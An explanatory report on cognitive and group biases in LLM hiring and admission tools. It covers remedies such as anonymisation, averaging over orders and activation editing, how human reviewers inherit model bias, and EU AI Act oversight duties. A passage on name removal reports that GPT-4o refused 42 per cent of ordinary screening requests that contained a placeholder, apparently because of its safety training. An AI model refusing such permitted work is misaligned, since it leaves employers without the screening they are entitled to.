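| Rewriting | 8.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The warning reduced GPT-3.5's framing gap but not GPT-4's. After the examples, GPT-3.5 called fewer than 1 per cent of either sex good at maths, which is the only reason its gender gap seemed to disappear. Llama-2-7B erred in the opposite direction, admitting at least 99.6 per cent of students under both questions after one example. Its framing gap was therefore almost zero, but its decisions were useless.

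In tests by Itzhak and colleagues, examples also had uneven effects. They reduced some models' tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable, but strengthened the certainty effect in Mistral's instruction-tuned version. Each bias needs its own examples, and one that illustrates a framing error may teach the model to prefer a particular answer.

Rewriting worked best for GPT-4's framing effect. The model admitted 27 per cent of students under one question and 28 per cent under the other, close to the 30 per cent that the prompt gave as typical. This does not show that it admitted the right students, because the profiles had no correct answers.

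Rewriting a prompt can reduce group bias only if it removes whatever signals the person's group. GPT-4 removed the student's sex from every prompt. GPT-3.5 left it in most of them, and its gender gap widened from 8.5 to 15.0 points. With only 400 prompts per experiment for these models, chance could explain an increase of that size, but there is no sign that rewriting helped.

To reduce anchoring, the researchers let the models review all the students and revise their decisions, because rewriting a prompt can't remove a model's earlier decisions from the conversation. The two Llama models changed 40 and 52 per cent of their decisions, GPT-4 changed 17.5 per cent, and GPT-3.5 changed 5.2 per cent. Without correct answers, nobody can tell whether these changes were improvements.

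A specific warning may work better than a general one. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues (2026) gave five models yes-or-no questions with a misleading remark, such as a claim that everyone else had given a particular answer. A separate model identified the kind of bias in the remark and wrote a warning about it. With the warning, average accuracy rose in all five models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better than they had without the misleading remark.

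That last result is less impressive than it looks because the remark always suggested the wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one alternative, so a model could improve by rejecting whatever the remark suggested. A fairer test would include some remarks that suggested the right answer. The warnings helped least when the user politely offered an opinion, and the separate model was also worst at detecting this kind of influence. The study did not test for group bias.

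### Removing names and other signals

If the model never receives an applicant's name, the name can't affect the decision. Hoffstedde and colleagues used the program OpenAI Privacy Filter to replace every candidate's name with a placeholder, and women's advantage almost disappeared. The women's and men's prompts had differed only in the name, so this result confirms only that the filter worked. An employer's applications contain other signals of gender.

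An anonymised résumé can still signal which protected group a candidate belongs to. Karvonen and Marks showed this with anonymised résumés that mentioned an alumni group. Some named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Race may not explain the whole gap, because the colleges can also differ in prestige. Languages and hobbies can be signals too, as in the Singapore audit by Tan's team.

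An employer can remove some of these details too, but many of them are relevant to the job. Knowing a language may be a qualification, and a cover letter with its dialect removed is no longer the applicant's own writing. Removing names is still worthwhile because a name has no bearing on merit, but it does not reduce the effects of order or framing.

It can also have side effects. GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety training. A neutral label such as "Candidate 14" might avoid the problem, but the employer would have to test it.

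### Removing anchors and averaging the answers

An employer can often reduce anchoring the same way, by removing the anchor. If an earlier score or decision isn't evidence about the applicant, the software can leave it out of the prompt and start a new conversation for each applicant. This is more reliable than asking a model to ignore a number still in the prompt.

A list must have some order, but software can vary it. Shuffling the candidates once prevents the same people from always coming first, but whoever comes first still gets the advantage. Averaging results over several orders can reduce that advantage. For a list of four, the software can submit four rotations, so that each candidate appears once in every position, and then combine the scores or ranks.

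When the model compares two candidates, the software can submit them in both orders and accept a winner only if the model chooses the same person both times. A model that picks the first candidate 63.5 per cent of the time, the average in Rozado's hiring test, must change its choice when the order is reversed for at least 27 per cent of pairs. The order decides the outcome for these pairs, so the employer can treat them as ties or give them to a person to review.

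The same method works for wording. The software can ask whether to admit a student and whether to reject her, convert both answers into admission scores, and average them. The effects of the two wordings cancel if one raises the score as much as the other lowers it. But the effects may be unequal, and the average depends on which wordings the college includes. GPT-4's two admission rates in BiasBuster average about 58 per cent, far above the typical rate of 30 per cent. A college with a fixed number of places would do better to rank students by their average score than to admit every student who gets a yes.

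The argument for averaging rests mainly on this arithmetic, and it is strong for position effects but weaker for framing. Averaging does not correct a group bias that is present in every version of the prompt. It also takes more requests, since combining four rotations with two wordings requires eight.

### Reconsidering the opposite question

Lim and colleagues developed DeFrame to reduce group bias that changes with a question's wording. The model first answers the question as asked, then rephrases it in the opposite framing, such as asking whether to deny a loan instead of whether to grant it. It compares the two versions, writes a short guideline for answering both fairly, and uses the guideline to revise its first answer. The process takes four requests.

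DeFrame reduced the average size of the bias score by 93 per cent and that of the framing disparity by 92 per cent across eight models on the ambiguous questions from *BBQ*. But a model could also do well on these questions by answering "unknown" more often. The researchers did not test whether the models still followed the evidence by using the *BBQ* questions that state the answer.

The yes-or-no scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues are a more relevant test. In these scenarios, DeFrame reduced both the average bias and the framing disparity, while other fairness prompts sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it. The scenarios have no agreed right answers, so the test can't show whether the decisions became better or worse.

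Much of the reduction in bias came from asking the model to revise its first answer. For Llama-3.1-8b on *BBQ*, this lowered the disability bias score from 7.0 to 1.5. Adding a guideline lowered it to 0.5, and adding the opposite framing lowered it to 0.2. The opposite framing had a larger effect on the framing disparity, whose size fell from 12.3 to 3.4 with revision and a guideline, and to 0.2 with the full method. For gender, the full method only reduced the disparity from 3.9 to 2.5. An employer could try the simplest version, revision alone, and add the other steps if the measured bias still depends on the wording.

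### Editing the model's internal representations

Instructing a model not to use race or gender leaves information about them in the model. Karvonen and Marks instead altered the model's calculations so that this information had less effect. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, and moving along that direction represents more or less of the concept.

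To find a direction for race, the researchers ran the model on Tamkin's scenarios with signals of Black and White people. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the difference to give a direction u of length 1. They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model processes an application, the edit replaces each activation v with

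v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose White names average 5 and Black names average 1, so the midpoint is 3. An activation at 4.6 moves to 3, and so does one at 0.8, while everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. The researchers did this for both race and gender, in every layer and for every word fragment.

They tested the edit on four downloadable models with about 110 real résumés from information technology. In the realistic prompts where instructions had failed, it reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the signal was a college, although they had found the directions using explicit statements and names. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

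The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In prompts where the models had shown no bias, the midpoint edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

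This is the best evidence that any of these remedies reduces group bias in realistic hiring prompts, but MMLU does not measure whether a model can pick good employees. The edit covers only race (Black and White) and gender (male and female), so age and disability would need their own directions and tests. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of most commercial models don't have. In medical triage, where a patient's sex can matter, the edit could remove information the model needs. The researchers did not test order or framing effects, and nothing in the method addresses them.

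### An order of work

Someone responsible for a screening tool can begin with the remedies whose effects are easiest to predict:

1. Measure the tool as the employer uses it, with the full prompt, including any company description and selection rule. Record the group gaps, the position and framing effects, and the noise floor.
2. Remove names, pronouns, irrelevant earlier scores and other details that the decision doesn't need.
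3. Judge applicants separately where possible. Where the tool has to compare them, average over orders, and add opposite wordings if the framing effect is large.
4. Measure again, and only then try instructions, warnings, rewriting or DeFrame, one at a time. Keep a change only if it helps in the full prompt.
5. If a serious gap remains, try a different base model. An employer who runs a downloadable model can also edit its representations.

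A remedy for one bias can worsen another or simply make the tool less useful, so the same checks have to follow every change.

| Check after each change | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Group gap under each order and wording | A bias that has moved to another version of the prompt |
| Position and framing effects | A fairness instruction that makes decisions less consistent |
| Overall approval rate | A gap that closed because the model now accepts or rejects nearly everyone |
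| Accuracy for each group, on cases with a known answer | Equal treatment that comes from worse decisions |
| Refusals and unusable answers | A filter that stops some applications from being judged |
| Signals that remain, such as colleges and dialect | A bias that no longer depends on names |

The accuracy check is the hardest, because employers seldom know who was qualified and past hiring decisions may be biased. A practical alternative is to test the tool on pairs of applicants in which one clearly meets the job's requirements and the other doesn't, with group signals and order balanced across the pairs. This won't show how well the tool ranks applicants of similar quality, but it will show whether a remedy has made the model ignore qualifications.

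The employer should also decide in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose, and set aside some applications for a final test. If it tries twenty instructions on the same applications and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap may be small by chance. Testing the chosen instruction on the reserved applications will show whether the improvement is real.

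## When people act on the model's advice

In a survey cited by the University of Washington (2025), 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Reviewers can overrule a recommendation they notice is unfair, but their own cognitive biases can let a model's group bias affect the final decision.

### How a bias gets past a reviewer

Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, is a tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. A recruiter with 200 applications to review in one afternoon might reject everyone the model rejected.

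Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who reads every application carefully, because a suggested score pulls her own score towards it. Some of this pull is reasonable, since the model's score may contain evidence about the applicant. But if the model has taken off 5 points because of a name, those points are not evidence, and the reviewer can't separate them from the rest. Suppose her final score is a weighted average of the model's score and the one she would have given alone, with weight w on the model's. Then

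final group gap = (1 − w) × reviewer's own gap + w × model's gap

If w is 0.3 and she has no bias of her own, the model's 5-point penalty becomes 1.5 points. The formula also describes over-reliance if w is the share of cases in which she copies the model, provided she copies it equally often for both groups.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and trust information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer with this bias accepts advice that fits her expectations of a group and questions advice that doesn't. Suppose a model rejects half the women and half the men. The reviewer accepts all its positive recommendations, but reverses 30 per cent of the men's rejections and only 10 per cent of the women's. She then selects 65 per cent of the men and 55 per cent of the women, although the model recommended both groups at the same rate.

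People can also rely on a system too little. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow a system's advice even when doing so would improve the decision. It reduces the influence of both biased and fair models.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far people follow racially biased recommendations. They analysed 1,526 screening tasks by 528 people in the United States. In each task, the participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for interview. Four candidates were well qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

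The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias. For the moderate bias, they copied the preferences of three embedding models, and for the severe bias, they recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as sales engineer.

| Simulated advice | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants choosing both White candidates |
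|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants who chose both White candidates also chose one of the others, so the 90 per cent figure is not a candidate's chance of selection. Under that advice, about 95 per cent of the qualified White candidates and 55 per cent of the other qualified candidates got an interview, an impact ratio of 0.58. Without advice, both rates were about 75 per cent.

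This is strong evidence that biased advice can determine whom reviewers choose among equally good candidates. It does not show that reviewers would pass over a better candidate, because the researchers chose résumés of similar quality. Participants also saw each level of bias in only one list, so they had little chance to notice a pattern that a recruiter might notice after months with the same tool. They came from an online panel, and their choices had no consequences for real applicants.

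Doubting the AI's advice gave participants limited protection from its influence. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its advice as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates. Taking an Implicit Association Test before the screening task seemed to make choices about 13 per cent less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their choices.

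### Professionals who often ignored the advice

Professionals relied on AI much less in a 2023 experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals, from Italy and Germany, each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

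The researchers randomly assigned each professional to work with no AI, a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" tool that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Both tools were small statistical models, not LLMs.

Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair tool and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair tool did not reduce the nationality bias.

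The generic tool reversed the gender gap even though its users often ignored it. Across both tools, professionals chose the applicant with the better overall grade only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart. Most professionals would have earned more by always following the advice. A tool can therefore change a group gap without controlling most decisions, because small effects in the same direction add up across decisions.

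The evidence for confirmation bias is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic tool more often when it agreed with their preferences. But in their statistical test, professionals' stated preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices equally whether they had the generic tool, the other tool or no tool.

Kaya and Bogers (2026) report a better result for human review in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there could check an AI's list of candidates before searching the database themselves. Recruiters working alone produced lists fairer by gender than the AI's, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who first checked the AI's candidates and then searched for more.

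However, the recruiters decided when to use the AI, based partly on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies with and without AI may have differed in other ways. The portal also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, which made stereotypes less likely to affect the recruiters' choices. The study shows that people and AI can produce fairer lists together in such a process, but not that the AI's advice made the recruiters fairer.

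### Keeping the bias after the advice stops

In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people repeated an AI's errors after they stopped using it. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The simulated AI was right about every type of sample except one, which it always classified wrongly.

In an experiment with 199 people, the group given AI advice misclassified 35 per cent of these samples, compared with 6 per cent for the unadvised group. After the advice stopped, the advised group still misclassified 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the unadvised group. The advised group also tended to make the same error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

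A further experiment with 197 people tested whether working alone first would protect them from copying the AI's mistakes. It did not, as the error rate on these samples among people who worked alone first rose from 7 to 37 per cent once the advice began. Among people who started with the advice, the rate was 37 per cent with it and 33 per cent after it stopped. About 81 per cent of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing mistakes is not enough to avoid copying them.

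The unaided part followed immediately, so these experiments do not show whether the bias lasts for weeks. They also involved coloured cells, and a recruiter might be more or less likely to absorb a bias about people. A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning reduced the bias people acquired.

An employer could ask reviewers to record their decision before seeing the model's, so that they form it independently, but they may still change it afterwards. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of cases when the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent when it agreed. If a reviewer and a model share a bias, the model's agreement gives the reviewer no reason to reconsider.

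### When advice reduces human error

AI advice can also make people's decisions less biased. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, and reported the results in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants answered questions designed to reveal common errors of judgment. One group had no chatbot, a second could choose to consult one, and a third had to message one at least once before answering. A fourth group also had to use a chatbot, but theirs encouraged them to reflect instead of giving answers.

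The table compares the group without a chatbot and the group that had to consult the ordinary one.

| Error | What the researchers varied | Effect without chatbot | Effect with required chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: sticking with a choice because of money already spent | How much a hotel room had already cost | 29 percentage points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias: judging a decision by its result | Whether a sensible route had led to a missed flight | 32 points | 10 points |
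| Anchoring | A random number shown before an estimate of daily US births | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Decoy effect, also called the attraction effect | Whether a worse version of one option was on offer | No increase in choices of the better version | A larger decoy effect |

The chatbot's design mattered. The reflective version did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect, but it made answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent when the dilemmas appeared in one particular order. In the decoy question, the ordinary chatbot could identify the decoy and still recommend the option that the decoy was meant to promote.

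The improvements may be somewhat exaggerated. Of the people who had to use the ordinary chatbot, 70 per cent finished, compared with 94 per cent of those without one, and those who left differed from those who stayed. The chatbot may also have reduced anchoring just by supplying the number of births, but a recruiter's question has no known answer for it to supply. BIT found no significant difference between the groups when participants later answered new sunk-cost and decoy questions without AI.

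The trial did not test group bias. A chatbot might help a recruiter ignore an irrelevant number and still recommend fewer women.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) measured group bias in simulated parole decisions by 48 people without expert training. Each person decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Sex and ethnic bias were significantly lower with both recommendations and charts than without AI, but adding the charts improved fairness only marginally over recommendations alone. The recommendations were balanced across groups and the researchers generated the charts' bias figures at random, so the experiment does not show that such a chart would help people correct an actually biased model.

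### Auditing the model and reviewer together

An auditor who tests only the model cannot predict the gap between groups in the final decisions, because reviewers may correct the model's bias, copy it or add their own. The auditor has to measure the decisions that reviewers make with the model's advice.

The test can use the same matched applications as an audit of the model, but each reviewer should see only one version of each application, because someone who saw both would remember the first. The auditor randomly assigns applications to appear with or without the tool's advice, and keeps the usual screen, instructions and time limit. As with a change of wording, the effect of the advice is an interaction. It is the gap between groups in final selection rates with advice, minus the gap without it. The table gives an invented example.

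| Who decides | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Reviewers without advice | 50% | 48% | 2 points |
| Reviewers with the model's advice | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

Here the advice adds 8 points to the gap the reviewers would have had without it. An employer who compared only the first and last rows would miss this harm. They would see that the reviewers halve the model's gap, and human review would look like a useful safeguard.

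The auditor can study over-reliance by randomising the advice, so that some reviewers see a recommendation to interview an applicant and others see a recommendation to reject the same applicant. Reliance is the difference between the two selection rates, and the auditor should calculate it separately for each group of applicants. If positive advice helps men more than women, for example, reviewers are applying it unequally, and confirmation bias is one possible reason.

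When the advice is a score, the auditor can randomly show reviewers a 60 or an 80. If the reviewers' own scores average 66 after seeing the lower number and 72 after the higher one, a 20-point difference in advice has moved their scores by 6 points, a pull of 0.3. These tests should use invented applications, or past ones that can no longer affect anyone, because random advice could keep a real applicant from getting a job.

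Such an audit needs about 4,900 decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point change in the gap, if about half the applicants succeed and the decisions are independent. That is about 1,225 decisions for each of the two groups with advice and the same number without, or 245 reviewers making 20 decisions each. Matching the applications can reduce the number. Consistent differences between reviewers can increase it, so the analysis has to treat each reviewer's decisions as a cluster. A small employer could not run this test alone, but a software supplier could run it with several customers.

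Ordinary records of how often reviewers overrule the tool for each group are easier to collect. A difference in these rates can be a warning sign, but it doesn't reveal the cause, because the applicants and the advice also differ between groups.

### What the law asks of human review

The Parliament Magazine cites British child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, but also cases in policing, medicine and sentencing where human oversight failed to prevent discrimination. The evidence from hiring supports keeping a person involved in decisions to consider unusual circumstances and hear complaints, but it does not justify assuming that this person will remove a model's group bias.

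European law relies partly on human review. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment and credit assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable reviewers to override the output and to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

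These duties do not yet apply to recruitment or credit systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 enacted the proposed delay, moving their start date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Awareness may not be enough even once the duties begin. Gaudeul and colleagues warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, yet these users followed it as readily as others followed the fair tool. Because every user of the generic tool received this warning, the experiment cannot show whether they would have relied on it more without one. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on developers, the law does not adequately address how a system's design and the reviewer's working conditions cause over-reliance.

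A recruiter might know about automation bias and still have too little time to read each application. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure the gap between groups after human review, so a reviewer could receive all the warnings and powers it requires without anyone checking whether her decisions are fairer than the model's.
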